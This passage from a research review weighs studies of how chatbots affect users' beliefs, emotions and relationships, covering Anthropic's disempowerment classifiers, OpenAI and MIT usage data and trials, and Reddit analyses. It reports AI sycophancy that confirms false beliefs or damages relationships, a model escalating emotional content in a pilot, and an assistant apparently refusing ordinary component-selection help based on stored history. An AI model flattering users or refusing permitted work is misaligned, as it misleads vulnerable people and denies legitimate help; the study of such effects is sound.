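A separate experiment in the same paper shows how much a grade can depend on wording. In one artificial conversation, a parent asks whether to turn the television back on to stop a three-year-old's tantrum. Two replies both recommend keeping it off, but the grading model classed the more commanding one as supporting disempowerment and the other, which adds that the parent knows the child best, as avoiding it. The researchers acknowledge that this grader is noisy and sometimes grades identical advice differently because of such wording. A different classifier produced the prevalence figures, but its instructions also call for a higher severity rating when Claude sounds certain.

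The scales rest on a philosophical view that people must discover their values for themselves. On this view, an assistant that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering the user, even when this is meant to help. Someone who thinks that people normally form their values by listening to parents, priests and friends would judge that risk differently. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this objection by treating deference as a problem only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that conflict with the person's own values. But this answer applies to actual disempowerment, while the scales for value judgments and actions use delegation as evidence of risk. The instructions even allow a mild risk rating when a user keeps asking for verdicts and Claude responds appropriately.

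Some flagged conversations don't fit the idea of disempowerment well. In one cluster, users asked for complete news articles, mostly on military and political topics, written to evade AI-text detectors. These users appear to have got exactly what they wanted, and if anyone was misled, it was probably the articles' readers.

The framework could also miss gradual influence. A user might get sensible advice every evening and slowly lose the habit of deciding for herself, without any single conversation looking harmful. The definition covers a lost skill only when the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't count if she has GPS. Losing the ability to make up her own mind presumably does, but detecting that loss would require a record of the same person over months.

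### Signs that distortion happened

Opus 4.5 looked for actualised disempowerment only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe. It found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of the whole sample (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), or about 720 conversations, which is roughly a tenth of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. It found actualised action distortion in 0.018% of the sample (0.016% to 0.021%), or about 270 conversations, which is about a fiftieth of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential.

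The two rates are based on different evidence. Signs of reality distortion included users accepting a false belief and then acting on it, for instance by ending a relationship or preparing a public announcement. Most of these users kept believing it. In cases of action distortion, users typically sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". A regretted message is counted only if the user returns to the conversation and mentions it, so the lower rate for actions doesn't show that distorted actions are rarer than distorted beliefs.

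Sharma and colleagues think both rates are probably lower bounds, because the rates exclude harm that users don't notice or mention. Some users may take years to recognize the harm, just as people sometimes realize only years after leaving a relationship that they had "lost themselves" in it.

This argument assumes that nearly all the flags are correct. Suppose that 300 of the 720 flags for reality distortion are false. The classifier would produce that many by wrongly flagging fewer than one in twenty of the conversations it checked and should have cleared. The remaining 420 true cases would make up 0.028% of the sample, so the published rate would overstate how common visible cases are. But if only a quarter of true cases leave visible signs, the total would be 1,680, or 0.11%, and the published rate would be far too low. Nobody has measured false flags or missed cases well enough to say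 which error is larger.

Even a correct flag would not show that the assistant influenced the user. A man who was convinced that his neighbours were stalking him before he opened Claude might have confronted them anyway. A user may also regret sending a message that said exactly what she meant, only because it got an angry reply.

### The rise in rated conversations

Sharma and colleagues also applied the same classifiers to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, sampling about 42,857 from each full month. Moderate and severe cases of both the distortions and the amplifying factors became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Vulnerability rose the most, and by November about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability. Actualised reality distortion reached about 1% in August before partly declining. The August rate was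 about twenty times that in the December sample, which illustrates why the researchers warn against comparing levels between rated and ordinary conversations.

A change in the mix of subjects can't explain the whole increase in rates of potential distortion. The six domains with the highest rates, including mental health and personal relationships, did make up a growing share of the rated conversations, while software's share fell. But Sharma and colleagues examined those six domains separately and found that the rates had risen within them too.

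The check doesn't rule out changes in who gives feedback or what they complain about within a subject. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month and the classifier flags 40 of them, or 4%. A better model then eliminates 300 complaints about capability failures, such as forgotten instructions, all from unflagged conversations. The 40 flagged conversations make up 5.7% of the remaining 700, although the assistant's influence on users hasn't changed.

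The study's own figures suggest that this effect was smaller in practice. The share of ratings that were positive rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If only complaints had disappeared, the total number of ratings would have shrunk by about 10%, which would lift a flagged share of 4% to about 4.4%. The timing also fits poorly, because most of the change in ratings had happened by April 2025, when 81.7% were positive, while flags rose sharply around June. The calculation isn't conclusive, because satisfied programmers may also have stopped leaving ratings, and the mix of conversations would then have changed more than the share of positive ratings suggests.

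Sharma and colleagues conclude that the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 can't be the only cause either, because the increase happened gradually over several months. A new model might also attract different users or encourage existing ones to confide more, so the explanations aren't fully separate.

The researchers also compared each domain's monthly popularity with its rate of potential distortion. In mental health, the two were strongly correlated (r = 0.92), as expected if users prefer conversations with potential distortion. But both had been rising for a year, and quantities that rise over the same period will correlate even if neither affects the other.

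### Conversations and people

A rate per conversation does not give the share of users affected. Suppose that everyone has 30 conversations a month and that each has an independent 0.076% chance of severe reality distortion potential. The probability that a given user has at least one such conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.00076)^30 ≈ 2.3%

The assumption of independence is doing most of the work here. In general,

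share of users affected = (conversations per user × rate per conversation) / average number of flagged conversations per affected user

If 100 users had 30 conversations each, about 2.3 of those 3,000 conversations would be flagged. If affected users averaged ten flagged conversations, about 0.23% of users would be affected. If every conversation of an affected user were flagged, the share would fall to 0.076%. The share also depends on the period measured. If flags were independent across conversations, about 24% of users with 360 conversations a year would have at least one flagged conversation in that year.

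Risky conversations seem more likely to be concentrated among certain users than to occur independently. Someone who thinks the intelligence services are following him will probably bring this up in more than one conversation, and several clusters describe people who consult Claude compulsively. But the researchers couldn't link conversations to users, so they couldn't measure this concentration.

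The same caution applies to Sharma and colleagues' illustrative calculation that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severe vulnerability. These figures count conversations rather than people. The researchers also apply Claude's rates to other assistants, although they expect rates to vary between providers because both the models and their users differ.

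An earlier Anthropic study, described in *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), did check how many conversations came from each person in its sample of 4,459,238 from April 2025. Anthropic classified some of these as emotional conversations, such as counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay. No category averaged more than 1.15 sampled conversations per user. Anthropic infers that a few very active users didn't drive its results, but notes that such users may exist.

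Users can have emotional conversations very often even if the sample contains a low average number per user. Suppose that every user who had any emotional conversations had 30 of them during the study period, and that the sample captured one conversation in 100. Most of these users wouldn't appear in the sample at all, and those who did would average about 1.15 emotional conversations each.

### Counts from other studies

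The 2025 study counts what people use Claude for and includes one measure of change during a conversation. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the emotional tone of the user's first three and last three messages in conversations with at least six user messages. In coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice, the tone usually ended slightly more positive than it began, and large swings were uncommon. This is mildly reassuring about users' moods but is weak evidence about distortion, because a user who thanks Claude for confirming a conspiracy theory would probably also register as more positive.

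OpenAI has published estimates for ChatGPT as shares of weekly users and of messages. Its October 2025 post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. DIGIT, a technology news site, gives figures of 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

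| Company | What it counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Anthropic | Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | Conversations |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | Messages |
| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | Weekly users |
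| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% | Messages |

The figures of 0.076% of Claude conversations and 0.07% of ChatGPT users are close only by coincidence, because Anthropic's figure concerns what Claude might do to a user's beliefs and OpenAI's concerns the state a user appears to be in. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance found sycophancy in 25% of conversations seeking relationship guidance. That figure is also hard to compare with the 8% from Sharma and colleagues, because it covers a narrower set of conversations and sycophancy alone may count as only mild on their scale.

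OpenAI's per-user and per-message rates give some idea of how concentrated flagged messages are among users. For psychosis or mania, the per-user rate is seven times the per-message rate. If the average user sent 28 messages a week, flagged users would average four flagged messages each. Outsiders can't calculate the real figure without knowing how many messages the average user sends.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the weekly figures to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and estimated that, in a single week, 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show a potentially unhealthy attachment. The total over a year would be about the same if the same people show these signs every week, but many times larger if new people do.

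EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's warning that these conversations are rare and difficult to detect and measure. This matters especially for the message rates, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages would produce the entire 0.01%.

These estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition. So many people use ChatGPT that some users would have psychosis whatever its effects. The quality of its replies is a separate question. DIGIT reports that experts consulted by OpenAI found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model in possible mental health emergencies, while OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes newer evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These can test how a model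 replies after a hundred messages, but they can't show how many people have such conversations or what happens to them afterwards.

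## Do heavy users differ from other users, and do they change over time?

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study with the MIT Media Lab, linked conversations to users, which Sharma and colleagues could not do. It compared heavy users with other users and followed the heavy users over three months. It also included a randomised trial that 981 people completed.

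Both studies concern users' emotional lives. The trial measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (signs of addiction such as preoccupation and loss of control). Neither study measured political or factual beliefs, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT changes what people think is true.

### Who counted as a heavy user

The platform study began in the last quarter of 2024, after OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. Phang and colleagues expected real-time speech to encourage emotional use more than typing does. Each day, the 1,000 users who had sent the most voice messages joined the heavy-use group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The comparison group was a random sample of other voice users, so it doesn't represent people who only type.

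This cut-off is extreme for a product that had over 400 million weekly users at the time. It also applies to a single day, so someone who talked to ChatGPT through one sleepless night could enter the group alongside someone who did so every night.

The researchers looked for emotional cues with EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 prompted classifiers. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If one of these detects its cue, a related group of narrower classifiers checks for specific behaviour. Twelve of the narrower ones cover the user's behaviour, such as preferring the chatbot to people for emotional discussions. Six cover the assistant's behaviour, such as calling the user "honey", and two cover exchanges between them, such as agreeing to be someone's girlfriend. The team made about 36 million classifications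 of just over 3 million conversations.

OpenAI validated each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and Phang and colleagues treat the results as descriptive statistics rather than precise judgments of individual conversations. A cue also does not by itself show harm. For example, "Thank you for being here" counts as affectionate language, but a user might say it after getting help with a tax form.

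### Emotional conversations come from a small group

Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and they triggered some classifiers, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often. But most heavy users had few emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the classifier in less than 1% of their conversations. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for loneliness and the top tenth for pet names may be partly different people.

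Heavy use is a poor measure of emotional use because it would include someone who practises Spanish aloud for two hours a day and exclude someone who confides in ChatGPT for ten minutes each evening.

The survey differences were smaller still. In mid-November 2024, 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 comparison users answered 11 questions in a pop-up survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Heavy users also reported slightly more distress at the idea of changes to the model. The survey probably missed many of the people who used voice most, because it appeared only on the website and OpenAI had initially offered Advanced Voice Mode only on mobile devices.

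About 400 survey respondents held most of their conversations in English. Among them, those who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional cues. This agreement between the survey answers and the classifier results is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. It doesn't show whether the conversations led people to see ChatGPT as a friend or whether people who already saw it that way talked to it differently.

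### How heavy users changed over three months

To study change, Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered a given classifier on each day. They then fitted a straight line through these daily shares:

share flagged on day *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + error

The slope *b* is the average daily change. A slope of 0.002, for example, means the share rises by 0.2 percentage points a day, or 18 points over 90 days. The researchers reported slopes for users with at least 14 days of use, roughly the top half of the heavy-use group.

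For most users, the share of emotional conversations barely changed over time. Among the rest, it mostly fell, though it grew for a small group. Phang and colleagues conclude that users in general did not shift much during the study, although a small subset did.

Some of these individual changes could be noise. A hypothetical user who has one conversation a day for 14 days, each with a constant 20% chance of triggering a classifier, would have a daily share of either 0% or 100%. By chance alone, the line fitted to those shares would typically rise or fall by about 34 percentage points over the two weeks. With 90 days of such data, it would still typically move by about 14 points.

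The way users were selected also affects the trend. If their busiest days were also their most emotional, some decline afterwards was likely from regression to the mean alone. The researchers also had no record of conversations before each user's first busy day, so they would have missed anyone who had gradually come to rely on ChatGPT over the previous months. A user whose share stayed at 40% throughout would count as stable, even if it had been rising for months before the records began.

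A steady share of conversations about a topic doesn't show that a user's life stayed the same. A hypothetical woman might discuss her boyfriend in two conversations out of five for three months while she gradually stops calling her sister. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that when users' emotional conversations increased, they couldn't tell whether the model's behaviour or something in the person's life had caused the increase.

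### The four-week trial

Phang and colleagues believe that platform users should have to opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being, so they recruited volunteers for a separate trial. They gave each participant a ChatGPT account, asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and offered $100 for completing the study. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 (39%) completed it, which required filling in all the main surveys, missing no more than three daily surveys in a row and having at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. The results therefore describe people willing to keep talking to a chatbot for a month, and they could be biased if people who felt worse were more likely to drop out.

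The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They instructed the neutral voice to be formal and emotionally restrained, and the engaging voice to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. Within each mode, some participants got a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. This produced nine groups of about 109 people.

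*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in detail. Its main conclusion changed between versions. The first version, from March 2025, reported several statistically significant differences between the assigned groups. The table gives that version's regression coefficients, adjusted for the participant's starting score, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. A dash means the researchers did not report a significant difference.

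| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open topics | More daily time (not assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | — | +0.03 (not significant) | — | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

In the revised version, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The differences first reported were small. If the coefficients are in scale points, the largest, 0.11 for emotional dependence, is about 15% of the standard deviation at the first measurement, and the 0.04 difference in loneliness is about 5%.

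The original estimates may also be unreliable because they adjust for how long people talked, which the assigned mode affected. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can undo the benefit of randomisation. Suppose a voice user and a text user both talk for six minutes a day. The voice user is about average for the engaging voice, but the text user is unusually keen for someone who has to type. These are different kinds of people, and the keen user may have been more prone to dependence from the start.

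The absence of significant effects doesn't show that the assistant's manner is harmless. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison between two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. If the engaging voice raised dependence by a full standard deviation in one person in twenty and had no effect on anyone else, the average difference would be only 0.05 standard deviations, and the trial would probably miss it. The platform data give some reason to expect this pattern, since emotional conversations were concentrated among a few users.

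Phang and colleagues list further limits. They thought that four weeks might be too short for meaningful changes, and that assigning topics and voices would reduce emotional use, which is usually voluntary. People assigned to a voice could still type, so the groups differed less than planned. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the starting scores already included any effect from that week.

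On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less, with a coefficient of −0.02 for each. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it and the season or holidays might explain both.

### More time, worse outcomes

The assignment probably affected how much people used the chatbot. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The time measure counted any pause longer than a minute as 15 seconds, so it missed much of the time people spent typing long messages, which may explain part of the gap between text and voice. But usage also differed between the two voices, and people who could choose their topic used the chatbot for longer (6.02 minutes) than those assigned personal (5.12) or practical (4.92) topics.

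Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and their use ranged from about 1 minute a day to almost 28. Those who used it for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with more problematic use, and they socialised less. Fang and colleagues kept this finding in their revised version and report that it held regardless of the assigned condition. Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time and found the clearest changes in the highest tenths, which had significant decreases in socialising and significant increases in dependence and problematic use. Average use in the trial was just over five minutes a day, so these people were heavy users only relative to the other participants.

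The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so differences in time spent account for less than 5% of the variation in how people's socialising changed (0.217² ≈ 0.047). The association is modest, and causation could run in either direction. For example, a person who quarrels with a friend in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more because she is seeing her friend less.

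People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (r = −0.09), and longer use was associated with a decline in socialising. However, those who started with the least social contact tended to improve slightly, and Phang and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as one explanation. Loneliness at the start predicted final loneliness far better than anything that happened during the trial, with a coefficient of 0.88.

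It is also unclear whether other traits lead to dependence or result from it. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it, but the researchers asked about trust only at the end of the trial, when dependence could already have increased it. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial also ended it with higher dependence.

Average loneliness fell during the trial by Phang and colleagues. Longer use was associated with loneliness, but this does not establish that longer use caused it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the study as an indication that talking to chatbots can increase loneliness.

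The trial provides weak evidence that extra time with ChatGPT is not very harmful in itself. The engaging voice group spent about 40% more time with ChatGPT than the text group but didn't end up significantly worse off. The evidence is weak because the difference was less than two minutes a day, and the voice might have benefits that offset the harm of longer use.

### Where the trial and the platform disagree

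In both studies, people who used ChatGPT more also had more emotional conversations. The evidence on voice use is conflicting. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, Phang and colleagues found that most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. This result alone does not show that talking aloud draws people into emotional exchanges.

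When the researchers randomly assigned the mode, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotional cues than text users. The assistant's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than in either voice mode. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The trial didn't exactly replicate ordinary use, but if voice itself had caused the large difference seen on the platform, some difference should have appeared in the trial too.

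The engaging voice showed more emotional cues than the neutral one, as its instructions required, but its users' own messages did not consistently contain more of these cues.

Long conversations create a further problem when comparing heavy and light users. In the trial, Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as flagged if any message in it triggered the classifier, so a longer conversation had more chances of a false alarm. They therefore recalculated the scores by asking how likely it is that a random selection of *K* messages from the conversation would include at least one flagged message. For a conversation of *N* messages, of which *m* are flagged, and with *N* at least as large as *K*, this is

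adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. If one message out of 40 is flagged and *K* is 10, the score is 0.25 instead of 1. The overall pattern survived this correction, although the scores of the heaviest users fell relative to the others. Part of their apparent emotionality had come from the length of their conversations.

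### Trials that change how the assistant behaves

Other researchers have varied traits closer to everyday worries about AI advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an assistant has more influence when it has information about its user. They asked 992 people to talk to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The trial lasted only five days, but it followed the same people through 4,960 conversations. One group's assistant received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user from outside the current session.

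How close participants felt to the assistant, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and received advice. Akbulut and colleagues also report that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek it from other humans. This could matter to the hypothetical woman with the boyfriend, who could ask her sister instead.

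The platform data are consistent with a modest role for personalisation. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions about themselves and the replies they want, and Phang and colleagues found that heavy users with and without such instructions had similar rates of emotional cues. Exposure mattered within five days in the trial, while most heavy users on the platform stayed much the same for months, possibly because the two studies observed different stages of use. Akbulut and colleagues started on people's first day with a new assistant, whereas OpenAI started after people had already become heavy users.

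The conclusion about exposure is less certain than the comparison between assistants because everyone in the trial used an AI, so a change in all three groups might also come from answering the same questions every day. The assistants were also more restrained than they might have been, because the model escalated the emotional content of conversations in a pilot with 119 people and the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this. They had planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations with at least 90% probability, but ended up with about 330.

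A four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly the assistant sought a relationship with the user. According to Akbulut and colleagues, this variation had some effect on attachment. In the same trial, letting the assistant draw on earlier chats had no detectable effect on social or emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. This suggests that a company can encourage users to see an assistant as a friend by giving it memory. On the platform, the people who called ChatGPT a friend had the most emotional conversations.

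Sycophancy may have more effect on people's relationships. Mitchell and colleagues describe a three-week trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how repeated conversations with sycophantic AI affect users' views of their relationships. Akbulut and colleagues report that sycophantic AI reduced satisfaction with human interaction in this trial. This is compatible with the null result of the OpenAI and MIT trial, which tested a lively voice rather than sycophancy. The platform study can't confirm or contradict the finding, because none of its 25 classifiers measures sycophancy and its survey asked whether ChatGPT had changed people's desire to be with others, not whether they were satisfied with their relationships.

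Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying beliefs in *Talk2AI*, which presents a dataset of 3,080 conversations in which 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety with an AI once a week for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-chat V3 or Mistral Large, and kept the model and topic the same throughout. After each session of ten exchanges, participants rated how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

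The conversations resemble a debate more than ordinary use. Participants had to write at least 50 words in their first message, and on-screen cards encouraged them to challenge the assistant. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's opening argument and never to let the user change the subject. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset. Random assignment allows a comparison of the four models among those who stayed, but there was no group without an AI, so we can't tell how much people's opinions would have shifted over the same month without one. The main measure also relies on people knowing how much a conversation has changed their minds.

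## What have independent researchers found about changes in opinion and behaviour?

Independent researchers have found changes in political and emotional writing on Reddit that may be linked to AI chatbots, and have studied the chat histories of people who reported harm from delusions. They know much less about whether regular use of an assistant changes ordinary political or factual opinions. One reason is that outsiders usually have only conversations, usage records or survey answers, while OpenAI could link all three in its study with the MIT Media Lab.

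### Who is missing from the data outsiders can use

| Source | What it contains | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation collections, such as WildChat | Conversations that users agreed to let researchers collect | People who would not discuss private matters on those terms |
| Shared transcripts | Single conversations that users chose to publish | People whose conversations were dull, embarrassing or incriminating |
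| Donated chat histories | One volunteer's conversations, sometimes over months | People who deleted their chats, distrust researchers or see nothing worth reporting |
| Panel surveys | The same people's answers on several dates | People who decline to take part or drop out |
| Social media posts | Public writing, often over many years | People who read without posting, or who never mention using an assistant |
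| Health records | Clinicians' notes about patients | People who never seek care, and patients whose clinicians don't ask about chatbots |

Of these sources, the hypothetical woman with the boyfriend would probably appear only in a survey, which wouldn't contain her messages. *DelusionEval* (2026), a study of how chatbots behave in conversations linked to delusions, notes that existing collections of general chats don't capture the long conversations of vulnerable users. If researchers searched WildChat for delusional conversations and found few, they would learn little about how common such conversations are.

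Donated chat histories are the closest substitute for a company's own records, because they can show one person's conversations over time. But they can also expose people who haven't consented. For example, a woman who donates her chats may include messages from her boyfriend, who never agreed to take part.

Surveys can reach a representative sample, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) cite one survey in which 13% of US teenagers used generative AI for emotional support and another in which 52% regularly used AI for companionship. They also describe a study in which Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Case notes include a professional's view of the patient, which chat logs lack, but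 neither Olsen and colleagues nor the researchers in an earlier case study of one patient analysed the conversations themselves.

Social media posts are plentiful and easy to collect, but researchers often find them by searching for the problem they want to study. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) looked for reports of assistants using what they knew about a user to resist or alter a request. Searches of Reddit, Hacker News and two app-review platforms returned 7,786 candidate records, and Yang kept 109. A separate search of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu added nine. These 118 reports can't show how common the behaviour is, because the search terms targeted complaints about it.

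In one case, an engineering student said that an assistant refused to help choose electrical components in a logged-in session but answered the same request in a logged-out one. The student's stored history may have caused the refusal. But assistants can also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, and Yang treats the case as unresolved.

### Political comments after the launch of ChatGPT

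Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied r/politics, Reddit's largest forum for political news. Their sample contains 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it. Because political discussion may change with the seasons, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design:

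estimated effect = (winter 2022–23 − autumn 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − autumn 2021)

Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with speeches in the 2021 Congressional Record. Democrats in Congress said "gun violence" more often than Republicans did, for example, and Republicans said "gas prices" more often. After ChatGPT's launch, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 to the left compared with the year before, comments by conservative-leaning authors moved about 0.003 to the right, and comments by neutral authors barely moved. Wang and colleagues calculate that a shift of this size would move a median partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

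The scores partly reflect what people write about. If gas prices rise and a driver complains about them more, her score will become more conservative, even if she blames the oil companies. Wang and colleagues compared their scores with those from seven machine-learning models and found only modest correlations.

The way the researchers classified commenters creates a more serious problem. They labelled each person liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by the average score of that person's comments from 1 June to 1 December 2021, which includes all of autumn 2021, one of the four periods being compared.

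Suppose an author has no steady leaning, but by chance her comments in autumn 2021 average −0.003. Wang and colleagues would classify her as liberal-leaning. In the winter her average returns to 0, and a year later it is 0 in both seasons. The estimated effect would be

(0 − 0) − (0 − (−0.003)) = −0.003

She appears to have moved left after ChatGPT's launch, although she didn't change that year. An author who happened to sound conservative in autumn 2021 would appear to have moved right. These apparent shifts are regression to the mean, but they would look like polarisation.

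The results fit this explanation well. The error should be larger for people who comment rarely, because an average of a few comments varies more by chance. Wang and colleagues found an effect about four times as large among less active liberal-leaning authors as among active ones, with a similar pattern among conservatives. The error should also appear suddenly at the cut-off date, and they found that comments became more polarised immediately after the launch. They attribute the first finding to greater use of ChatGPT by less active authors, which may be right. Classifying authors only by their comments from June to August 2021 would remove the overlap and help show which explanation is correct.

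Wang and colleagues also repeated the analysis with false launch dates, which should produce no effect. Most of these tests came out as expected, but when they moved the date six months earlier, less active authors shifted in the opposite direction. Tests with earlier dates can't rule out the influence of events after the launch, such as the criminal referral of Donald Trump on 19 December 2022.

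The evidence that ChatGPT wrote some of the comments is weak too. Wang and colleagues couldn't see who used it, so they relied on signs such as a comment's length, its predictability and its score from an older OpenAI detector. This detector gave the average comment in the sample only a 28.6% probability of being human, although three of the four periods came before ChatGPT existed, so it seems to mistake a lot of human writing for machine writing. Wang and colleagues labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as "LLM-assisted", regardless of how many people used ChatGPT.

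The researchers found that comments flagged as AI-assisted moved towards the view of the post they answered, and interpreted this as sycophancy. Agreeing with a fellow partisan would make a reply more extreme, while agreeing with an opponent would make it more moderate. This is a plausible account of how an assistant could polarise a forum where people mostly talk to their own side. But the detector makes errors, so some of the flagged comments may have been written without AI by people with a bland style.

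Comments on r/politics also became slightly less hostile and toxic. The decline was clearer among active authors, who showed little sign of using ChatGPT, so it may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments may instead have encouraged everyone else to be more polite.

### Replika users on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had better evidence of who used a chatbot. The researchers searched Reddit's forum for Replika, an app that provides an AI friend or partner, and selected people who had written phrases such as "my Replika". They then collected each person's Reddit posts and comments from the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum.

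Yuan and colleagues compared these people with three other groups: members of forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, members of forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and Reddit users who had not posted about AI assistants. To account for earlier differences between the groups, they compared people with similar propensity scores. Each score was the estimated probability that someone would join the Replika group, based on how often they had previously posted, which words they had used and how often they had expressed distress. The final sample had 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

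Replika users' posts came to contain more language associated with loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The estimated effect on loneliness language was 63% relative to people who didn't post about AI, 91% relative to the chatbot group and 106% relative to the voice-assistant group. For language about suicidal thoughts, the estimates ranged from 28% to 52%. The absolute changes were small. In a second analysis, which subtracted the change in each comparison group, loneliness language increased by between 0.44% and 0.58%. If these are percentage points, that is about five extra posts per 1,000.

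These two findings are more convincing because both increases appeared relative to all three comparison groups. Other results depended on the comparison group. In the second analysis, for example, Replika users' posting frequency rose sharply relative to people interested in voice assistants but fell relative to the other two groups.

The main weakness is that people chose to use Replika, and something in their lives may have led them to it. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, one of whom had lost a partner and then talked to a chatbot persona that resembled her. Such a loss could make someone write more about loneliness even if the app had no effect or helped a little. Matching people on their previous year of posts wouldn't correct for a loss that came just before they joined the forum, because the loss would hardly affect the year's average.

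The dates are also imprecise. Someone may have used Replika for months before posting about it, so the "before" year could include part of the app's effect. Joining the forum may itself change what people write about, because lonely language such as "my Replika is the only one I can talk to" is normal there. If the analysis included posts from Replika forums, some of the increase could come from these conversations.

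People who write more about loneliness aren't necessarily lonelier, either. Several of the interviewed users valued their companion as a place to discuss feelings without being judged. People who get used to describing their feelings to an app might also describe them more openly on Reddit. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't mention a psychological problem may still have it.

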